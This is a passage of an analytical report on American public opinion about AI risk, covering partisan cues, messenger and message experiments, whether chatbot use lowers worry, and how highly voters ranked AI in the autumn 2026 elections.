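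The first real test of whether opinion changed came on 5 November, two days after the midterms, when YouGov again asked Americans what effects AI would have on society (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026). In both June 2025 and March 2026, 47% expected negative effects. Given YouGov's usual sample sizes, only a November figure of about 53% or more would indicate a real change, and even that would not show whether the September warnings or the October disclosures were responsible. A figure near 47% would mean that the autumn changed how often Americans thought about AI but not their opinion of it.

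## Do people take their view of AI risk from party leaders and experts?

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI. Someone who knew little about AI could have formed a view by siding with whichever speaker they already trusted. If many people did so, a poll showing public support for an AI law may reflect little more than what leaders had said about it.

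### How an elite cue works

Few people have the time to judge for themselves whether an AI model could escape human control. It is easier to borrow the view of a politician or expert who usually seems right. The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of this in the 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In a simplified version, a message changes people's minds only if they hear it and then accept it, so

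share who change their mind = share who hear the message × share of those hearers who accept it

If 40% of Republicans heard Trump dismiss the warnings and a fifth of those people stopped worrying as a result, Republican concern would fall by eight points.

People who ignore politics rarely hear party leaders' messages. People who follow it closely hear most of them, but they know which party each speaker belongs to and tend to reject what the other side says. So the people who follow politics most closely should change their views most when the parties' leaders agree, and be the most divided by party when the leaders disagree.

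Scientists and company heads can also give cues. Whether their warnings reach supporters of both parties depends on whether people see the speaker as neutral or as belonging to a side.

### The parties have changed places

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, as they had been since 2021, but the difference had disappeared by June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). YouGov polls now show that liberals and Democrats are clearly the more worried side. The row about "a technology" comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the left-hand group's figure minus the right-hand group's.

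| Question and date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI, August 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race, 2023 | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| YouGov: concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, early 2026 | 46 | 37 | +9 |
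| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race, September 2026 | 61 | 44 | +17 |
| Economist/YouGov: risks of AI are very serious, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | +24 |

Most of the rows come from different questions, so the steady trend in the last column may not be real. Only Pew's question and YouGov's question about AI ending the human race appear twice. YouGov also divided people by ideology on that question and by party on its other two.

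Pew's national figure for concern barely changed between 2023 and 2025 because a five-point rise among Democrats offset much of a nine-point fall among Republicans. If Pew interviewed about 2,400 supporters of each party in 2025, chance alone could produce a change of roughly three points, so both changes are probably real. Some of the Republican fall may overlap with the fall among people aged 50 to 64, since older Americans lean Republican.

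On the question about AI ending the human race, all of the change came from liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points while conservatives' fell by one. There are only two readings, though, so conservative concern could have dropped after 2023 and recovered, as the national figure did.

Jason Jones's daily survey dates the crossover more closely. Jones asked respondents which party they belonged to or leaned towards, and found that Republicans' average support for further AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed ahead. That was the month after Trump won the presidency and the Republicans won both houses of Congress. The date is less exact than it looks. Jones recruits about 330 people a month, and if 140 of them side with each party, the margin of error on the gap between the parties in any one month is

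1.96 × 1.6 × √(2/140) ≈ 0.37

on the seven-point scale. The lines could have crossed some months earlier or later. The divergence itself is well established, because the statistical test of whether the two parties' trends differ uses all 25 months of data.

Other polls found much less of a party divide. In an October 2025 survey of Americans, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Its model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April and found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed AI unfavourably. When asked which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

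A large party gap appears in September 2026 questions about catastrophe and serious risk, but not in general questions from 2025. The gap may have grown over that year, or questions about catastrophe may divide the parties more than questions about daily life do.

### Leaders' words or a change of president?

Jones suggests three reasons why Republicans became keener on AI than Democrats. Republicans may have liked its growing commercial use, Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk, or people may see more to gain from a powerful new technology when their own party is in power.

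That third reason doesn't require any politician to say anything about AI. A Democrat who trusted the Biden administration to control AI might have started worrying on election night, and a Republican might have relaxed. With party cues, people instead change their minds because their leaders have taken a position. The two explanations lead to different expectations. If people are reacting to a change of president:

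- the parties should move apart around the election, whatever their leaders are saying about AI
- similar gaps should appear on other questions that depend on trust in the government
- the gap should reverse when the other party wins

The timing of the crossover fits a change of president better. In Jones's data, opinion crossed before Trump took office in January 2025, so before his administration had any record on AI. Campaign speeches could have influenced voters earlier, but then Republican support should have risen during the campaign, not only once the result was known. Jones's monthly samples are too small to show which happened.

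Trust in regulators also depends on party. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Pew asked this only once, so some of the difference may be older than Trump's second term. Republicans could well have preferred American to European regulators under Biden too.

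Democrats and Republicans differed by nine points on YouGov's question about "a technology" ending the human race, which did not mention AI. Democrats were apparently more anxious about technology in general in early 2026, when Republicans were in power. This general anxiety could account for part of the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives over AI, but not necessarily nine points of it, because liberals and Democrats are not the same group.

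A change of president can't so easily explain a gap that widened after June 2025, since Trump was in office throughout. If the widening is real, people may have been reacting to his actions, such as the December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws, or to what he said in September 2026. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 45% of independents called the risks very serious, much closer to the Democrats' 53% than to the Republicans' 29%. If independents show what Republicans would have thought without their party's influence, that influence lowered the Republican figure by 16 points. This is a generous estimate, because Republicans differ from independents in many ways besides listening to Trump.

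Two other changes could produce a gap without any leader persuading anyone. Young adults have soured on AI fastest, and they are more likely to be liberal, so age may explain part of the rise in negative views among liberals. People also change parties. If AI enthusiasts moved to the Republicans around the 2024 election, average Republican support for AI would have gone up even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Only a panel survey that began before the election could detect this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel has results by party, but both waves took place in 2026, after the two parties' views had crossed in Jones's data.

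The change of president therefore better explains why Republicans became less worried than Democrats between 2023 and 2025. Trump's statements may have widened the gap since, but no poll has yet measured that. If Republicans take their view of AI from him, their support for safety measures should have risen more than Democrats' in October, after he signed the White House Accord on 29 September.

### Republicans who want rules that their president opposes

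Party cues poorly explain what Republicans want the government to do about AI. The best evidence comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans, which concentrated on five Republican-voting states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one swing state, Michigan. By the time of the survey, Republican leaders in Congress had twice failed to pass preemption, and Trump's executive order had called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

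Nationally, about 80% of likely voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI. Trump and Harris voters both strongly supported regulating AI. About 70% of all voters thought a company should face major fines if its AI system shut down a power plant or gave instructions to a terrorist. Support for liability in these cases tended to be higher in the Republican states than in the country as a whole.

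Even without results by party, a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll supports the same conclusion. It found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If 30% of adults are Republicans, then at least 53% of Republicans supported the standards. That minimum assumes that the other 14% of respondents, who were opposed or had no opinion, were all Republicans, which would leave 16 of every 30 Republicans in support.

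Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. They told each respondent about one candidate for Congress, whose party (Democrat or Republican) and position they chose at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score for each combination of party and position is the share who said more likely minus the share who said less likely.

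Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had his highest vote shares, but not in the rest of the country. In states that voted heavily for Harris, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption. If Republicans were just following Trump's cues, the states that gave him the most votes should have been the most willing to accept preemption. One likely reason they were less willing is that preemption takes power from state governments, which Republicans control in those states.

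The experiment has weaknesses. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. They randomised the candidate's party and position but not where the respondent lived, so comparing red and blue states means comparing different kinds of people. The institute opposes preemption, which is another reason for caution, although the researchers say they tried to word every question neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

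Trump might still reduce Republican support for AI regulation if his opposition became widely known. Cues only work on people who have heard them, and a dispute over preemption gets far less attention than one over immigration. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump opposes a particular AI law, then comparing the two halves' support for it. Toscano and Stone told respondents the candidate's party but did not mention the president's view.

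### Does it matter who gives the warning?

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented Politico's September poll as a sign that most Americans believe what AI leaders say about the danger, but many of those people may have been afraid before hearing them. A better test of a speaker's influence is to give people the same message from different speakers.

Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by five prominent people without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman on scientific progress (38%), the White House adviser David Sacks on cutting red tape (35%) or the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI possibly the best thing our civilisation has created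 (32%). These figures measure the appeal of the words alone. Finding out how much each name added or took away would require comparing them with the answers of people who saw the names.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether the messenger matters by randomly assigning 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, which was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI consumes as much as whole countries) and came from either a scientist or a news report. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and the group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5.

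| Text | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the content from positive to negative moved people by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved them by two points at most. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, that result could easily be chance.

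The study is good evidence that a scientist is no more persuasive than a journalist on AI's energy use, though the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. It provides little evidence about party cues, because neither messenger belonged to a political side. People may also have weaker party loyalties on this subject than on one Trump has spoken about.

Warnings from AI company leaders seem to persuade liberals more than conservatives. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups, held in July and August 2026, that heard an argument for worrying about catastrophic risk that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet participants supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they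 worried about catastrophe.

Focus groups are small and not random. Nobody heard the same argument without the three names, so Engagious can't say whether conservatives distrusted the speakers or the claim. Still, the result came before the company heads' September warnings and suggests who would have listened to them. If conservatives nationwide reacted the same way, the warnings would have raised concern mostly among liberals, opening a gap between the parties without any action by either party's leaders. YouGov's results on extinction show this pattern, but they cover too long a period to link it to the warnings.

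### What arguments do to beliefs

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded.

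Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Those who said they had previously heard little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
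| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what we would expect, since people with few existing opinions have the least to resist cues and arguments with. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before. That would produce the same pattern even if familiarity made no difference. The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

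The study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same questions before and after hearing a speaker argue for one side may feel pressure to agree. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The audience was very different from the public, with a median starting estimate of about 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The study shows that an hour of argument can move interested people's estimates by a few points on the same evening, but it is unknown whether they still held those views a month later.

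Critics have worried that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from harms it is already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

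Most people can evidently worry about extinction and everyday harms at once. Talk of extinction could still distract newspapers, which have limited space, and legislatures, which have limited time, but an experiment on individual readers can't detect that. Nor can it measure the effect of seeing such headlines for years. The finding does mean that a rise in fear of extinction in the polls need not reduce support for rules on everyday harms.

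### Believing a warning and acting on it

People may believe that AI could kill everyone and still do nothing about it. In the poll reported by Jain, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only about 2% both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues.

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, wanted to learn which harms from AI move people to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal, planned message experiments with about 1,600 people and eight conditions. The British trial it published in March 2026 included 3,467 adults. The researchers had them read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

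On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the strongest theme at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, extinction was about a seventh as effective as environmental harm at making people willing to act. The scores aren't percentages of people who would act.

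More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes very little effort for someone already filling in a survey. If the trial kept its eight planned conditions, each had about 430 people. With groups of that size and this overall signing rate, the rates for two themes would need to differ by about six points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

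Messages about extinction also did worst on average in an American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the theme that worked best depended partly on politics.

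This method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message convincing. But it only ranks messages against one another, and someone who found all 18 boring would still have to pick favorites. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people who find a message compelling may not do either. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

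Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test did not measure any of them. The explanations also support the strategy the researchers favour, which is for campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

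The British and American results agree about extinction but differ on which theme ranks first. Job losses were the strongest theme in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but came well below environmental harm in Britain. Brodeur and colleagues found that even environmental messages change what people believe much more than what they want done. Negative texts lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised their support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. The texts also lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9 points.

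Warnings of extinction may still help build political pressure, even though they do poorly in message tests. AI rose in priority during the autumn of 2026, though the warnings were only one possible cause. The tests also hold constant how many people hear each message, which varies enormously outside them. In Zaller's terms, they measure acceptance but not reception. A warning that is a seventh as effective as another can have the same total effect if seven times as many people hear it, and few local campaigns about jobs or electricity get as much coverage as the head of an AI company does by saying that the technology might kill everyone.

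## Does using AI make people less worried about it?

Americans are using AI more but are no less worried about it, even though people often expect fear of a new technology to fade with familiarity. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). In February 2026, Pew found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and that 38% of employed adults used them for work tasks. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in August 2023.

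Another series, the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, shows something similar. By December 2025, 52% of American adults had used AI assistants for work or study. Positive views of AI's effect on society had grown into a majority, but negative views had not fallen to match, because the neutral group had shrunk. (Pew's respondents were far gloomier, with only 16% expecting a positive effect on society over 20 years, so the questions or the samples must differ a good deal.)

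Either using AI reassures people and something else worries them more, or using it doesn't reassure them.

### Users and non-users differ before anyone uses anything

Polls differ on whether people who use AI worry about it more than people who don't. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, against 37% of those who never used them. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a broader question and found the reverse, with 29% of heavy users expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) also cites earlier research in which frequent users trusted generative AI more and saw less risk in it.

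Age probably explains much of YouGov's gap. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over, and young adults presumably used AI the most. Age can't easily explain the whole gap, because even if every frequent user were under 30, age alone would put their level of concern at only 60%. Frequent users were also much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause in AI development. Perhaps many non-users had not thought about AI enough to worry about it.

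Age probably made the gap between users and non-users in Annenberg's poll look smaller than it is. People aged 65 and over were the most likely not to have used AI (34%) and the least likely to expect negative effects (30%). Among people of the same age, the gap would probably be more than 25 points.

A bigger problem is that people choose whether to use AI partly based on what they already think of it. The University of South Carolina found that the share of non-users who gave lack of trust as a reason had doubled in a year. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots say the reason is lack of interest rather than lack of access or ability. Controlling for age, education and politics doesn't solve the problem, because two people alike in all three can still differ in how much they trusted AI to begin with. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport*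 (2026) relates AI use to attitudes in a Pew survey with eight such controls, and calls the result exploratory for this reason.

### Following the same people

In spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Danish researchers asked people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks. In 2024 they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 people who answered both times, 1,195 had used it. The panel grew out of a diabetes survey, so about half its members had diabetes and the average age was about 65.

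In 2022, 62% of the Danes who would later use ChatGPT already thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who would not. Anyone who had surveyed them only in 2024 could have mistaken this existing 27-point gap for an effect of using ChatGPT.

Using ChatGPT may have helped people who had no opinion form one, usually a favourable one. Among those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of users saw more benefits than risks by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the researchers found that the odds of moving from "don't know" to "benefits", rather than staying unsure, were 3.2 times as high for users (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4). In an unweighted analysis, users were also more likely to move from "don't know" to "risks". Among people who already had an opinion, users were no more likely than non-users to change sides.

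The panel as a whole became more sceptical over the same two years. The share who saw more benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw more risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Users became more sceptical too, though less than non-users, so something other than ChatGPT use must have been lowering opinion of AI. Users may have differed from non-users in some way the researchers did not measure, such as following technology news more closely.

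Annenberg's panel covers a shorter and more recent period, the four months between its two 2026 waves. The published results group the respondents in each wave by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users "many times" or almost every day.

| Use of AI in the past month | Interviews, Feb–Mar | Expect negative effect on US | Interviews, Jun–Jul | Expect negative effect on US |
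| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 195 | 46% | 253 | 54% |
| Light | 585 | 47% | 583 | 40% |
| Heavy | 546 | 34% | 483 | 29% |

None of the three groups clearly became more or less worried over the spring. Users appeared to grow calmer and non-users more worried, but the groups are so small that chance could produce a change of about 12 points among non-users and about seven among light or heavy users.

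The groups also don't contain the same people in both waves, because Annenberg sorted respondents by their latest answer. Between the waves, the share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who said they used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Summer holidays from work and school may be one reason. Suppose 60 light users gave up AI in the spring, and 45 of them expected it to harm the country. The share expecting harm would rise from 46% to 53% among non-users and fall from 47% to 44% among light users, even if nobody changed their opinion.

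A fairer test would group the 1,241 people who answered both times by whether they had started, stopped or continued using AI, then compare how each group's answers changed. Annenberg has published the change among these people only for all of them together, and it was too small to distinguish from zero.

### When researchers decide who uses AI

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one that measured attitudes to AI. In July 2023, the researchers had 1,041 British adults of working age rewrite a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two essays on universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI, jobs and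 social policy. The percentages show how many agreed with each statement or thought it likely.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 | +3 to +14 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 | +1 to +14 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 | −14 to −2 |
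| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 | −16 to −4 |
| AI or other technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 | −7 to +2 |
| I will lose my job because others have better technology skills | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 | −3 to +4 |

Using ChatGPT for less than half an hour made people more favourable to AI on all four general questions, but did not detectably change how many feared for their own job. Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction on both counts.

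Using AI might reduce support for one kind of government action while raising support for another. People who had used ChatGPT were less keen for government to limit AI, but their support for government-provided training was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to gain from AI themselves but wanted help for workers who would not. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), covers only the effects on job fears and support for training.

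The sample is the main weakness. YouGov had to recruit people who already had a ChatGPT account, and only 16% of the 34,211 people it asked in spring 2023 had one. Two-thirds of the participants were male, and about 80% had a degree. Most were not regular users, since 23% said they never used their account and only 30% used it weekly. Haslberger and colleagues argue that their estimates are probably conservative, because complete beginners might be more impressed. That may be true of people who hadn't got round to trying ChatGPT, but it's doubtful for those who avoid it because they distrust AI, and an experiment on account holders can't show how they would react.

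The experiment also measured attitudes only once, right after the tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang give a reason to doubt that such effects last. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals with degrees two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. A random half got access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Those with access finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work higher. They also became more excited and more concerned about AI's future effects on their occupations, and slightly more optimistic overall.

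All of those changes in attitude had disappeared two weeks later, but after two months 42% of the people given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. Noy and Zhang conclude that the changes in attitude were a reaction to first encountering the technology.

A third experiment, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a first encounter with a chatbot changes views of AI in general or only of that chatbot. In April 2023, the researchers randomly assigned some of 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who had the conversation feared that chatbot less, enjoyed it more and had a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but their fear of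 AI in more abstract or speculative areas and their hopes for what AI might do for society did not change.

Schmidt and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Haslberger and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT made people less likely to see a threat to humanity. The smaller study may simply have missed the effect. With about 110 people in each group, it would probably have detected only differences of at least

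2.8 × √(2/110) ≈ 0.38

standard deviations. Haslberger and colleagues' ten-point fall, from 49% to 39%, is a shift of about 0.26 standard deviations. An effect of that size could have spread to views of AI in general without showing up among 220 people.

### Having an algorithm as a boss

Many people encounter AI when it makes a decision about them, for example on a loan or a job application. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment on this by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv. In February 2023 they surveyed American workers on an online labour platform about using algorithms in public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and how to distribute food stamps. The workers then applied for a better-paid task. Some were told that an algorithm had decided whether they got it, and others that a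 member of staff had. The researchers had actually assigned the decisions at random. Everyone did the same work, rating expert comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion.

Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered another survey, which appeared to come from a different employer. Having an algorithm as a boss had made no detectable difference to their views on AI in public decisions, whether it had given them the better task or denied them that task. The workers had clearly noticed the algorithm, because those whose tasks it assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort.

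Workers who had read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, while those who had read unfavourable comments were eight points less likely to support it. Initial sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading the favourable comments, but views on using AI in parole decisions hardly moved in either direction. The workers were paid to read and rate each comment, so they gave the comments much closer attention than most people give the news. In the Dutch panel study, ordinary news exposure had no detectable effect on views of ChatGPT's impact.

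The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of using a chatbot, because the workers did not use the algorithm themselves. It does suggest that people don't readily draw conclusions about AI policy from their own dealings with AI. Similarly, in a separate small experiment, 52 participants saw more empathy in a chatbot after five days of friendly conversations with it, but their general attitudes to AI had not changed.

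### How use can reassure people while worry rises

Suppose using AI does make people less worried, and that the effect lasts. Its influence on national opinion depends on how many people start using AI:

change in national concern ≈ (growth in the share of users × effect of use) + change that affects everyone

The share of Americans who use chatbots grew by 16 points in two years. If each new user became ten points less likely to see AI as a serious threat, as in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, national concern would fall by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. Even a rise from no users to 49% would lower it by only about five points. If news, warnings or fears about jobs raised everyone's concern by more than that, national concern would still rise. The Danish panel fits this account, since users and non-users both became more sceptical, but users less so.

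People also judge what AI does for them separately from what it does to society, and those who use a chatbot learn mostly about its value to them. Good Morning America reports that in Pew's 2026 data, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 37% expected one on themselves. Older adults were less negative on both questions, with a gap of about nine points.

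Annenberg's June–July results show which worries go with non-use and which don't:

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

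Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about education, where they may have seen the benefits for themselves, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Most heavy users (63%) also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. If using AI made people generally complacent, these figures should differ more.

The same person can be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. Enock and Margetts surveyed a British sample, most of whom used chatbots, and found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. Someone with both feelings may use AI every day and still tell a pollster that they are more concerned than excited.

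### Most of the experiments tested 2023 models

Haslberger and colleagues, Noy and Zhang, Schmidt and colleagues, and Margalit and Raviv all ran their experiments between January and July 2023. Two of the experiments used GPT-3.5, and most of Haslberger and colleagues' participants probably did too, since few ChatGPT users had paid accounts. The Danish follow-up dates from 2024. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that ChatGPT was new in mid-2023 and not yet deeply integrated into workplaces, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more.

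The effect of a more capable model depends on why ChatGPT reassured people in 2023. They may have been reassured because they found it useful, as most of Haslberger and colleagues' participants who used it did. A better model should then reassure them more. Or they may have been reassured because they discovered how limited it was. When participants described in their own words how to deal with AI's effects on work, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about its limitations and slightly less about job losses. Schmidt and colleagues' participants also became more critical of what the chatbot could do. If people were reassured by seeing what AI could not do, a 2026 model would reassure them less and might frighten them. Repeating Haslberger and colleagues' experiment with a current model, and asking the same questions again a month later, would help show which explanation is right.

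## Do voters care enough about AI risk to change how politicians act?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but that alone gives a member of Congress little reason to vote for it. Opposing a popular rule hurts a politician only if some of the rule's supporters vote for an opponent, stop donating or organise a campaign. Suppose 80% of a district's voters favour an AI safety law and 2% would change their vote over it. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by four points, enough to decide a close race. If nobody would switch, the 80% support would not affect the result. Meanwhile, a company that stands to lose from the law may spend millions of dollars against the politicians who sponsor it.

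### How high voters rank AI

In early October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among their top five issues, about as many as chose crime or taxes, according to Navigator Research. Far more chose jobs and the economy (44%) or health care (41%), and even more chose inflation. Because each person picks five issues, AI could reach 21% without being anyone's first concern.

Few people choose AI when asked for the single most important issue. In an October NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, in which 3% called data centers the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues.

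The hardest test of whether voters care about AI is the open-ended question about the country's most important problem, where AI competes mainly with the economy. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 38% named an economic problem in August 2026 and 31% in September. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has been Americans' top issue for four years and that its importance reached a new high in October. So declining concern about inflation does not explain AI's rise on Navigator's list.

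The questions below, all from October and November 2026, give very different impressions of how much voters care.

| Poll | Question | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Data centers should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| Navigator Research, October | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
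| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers were "crucial" to my vote | About 25% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote for Congress | 56% |

A TrueDot experiment explains part of the spread. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could explain a gap of about five points, but not this 24-point gap. Many people will say an issue had some influence on them when asked how much it mattered rather than whether it did.

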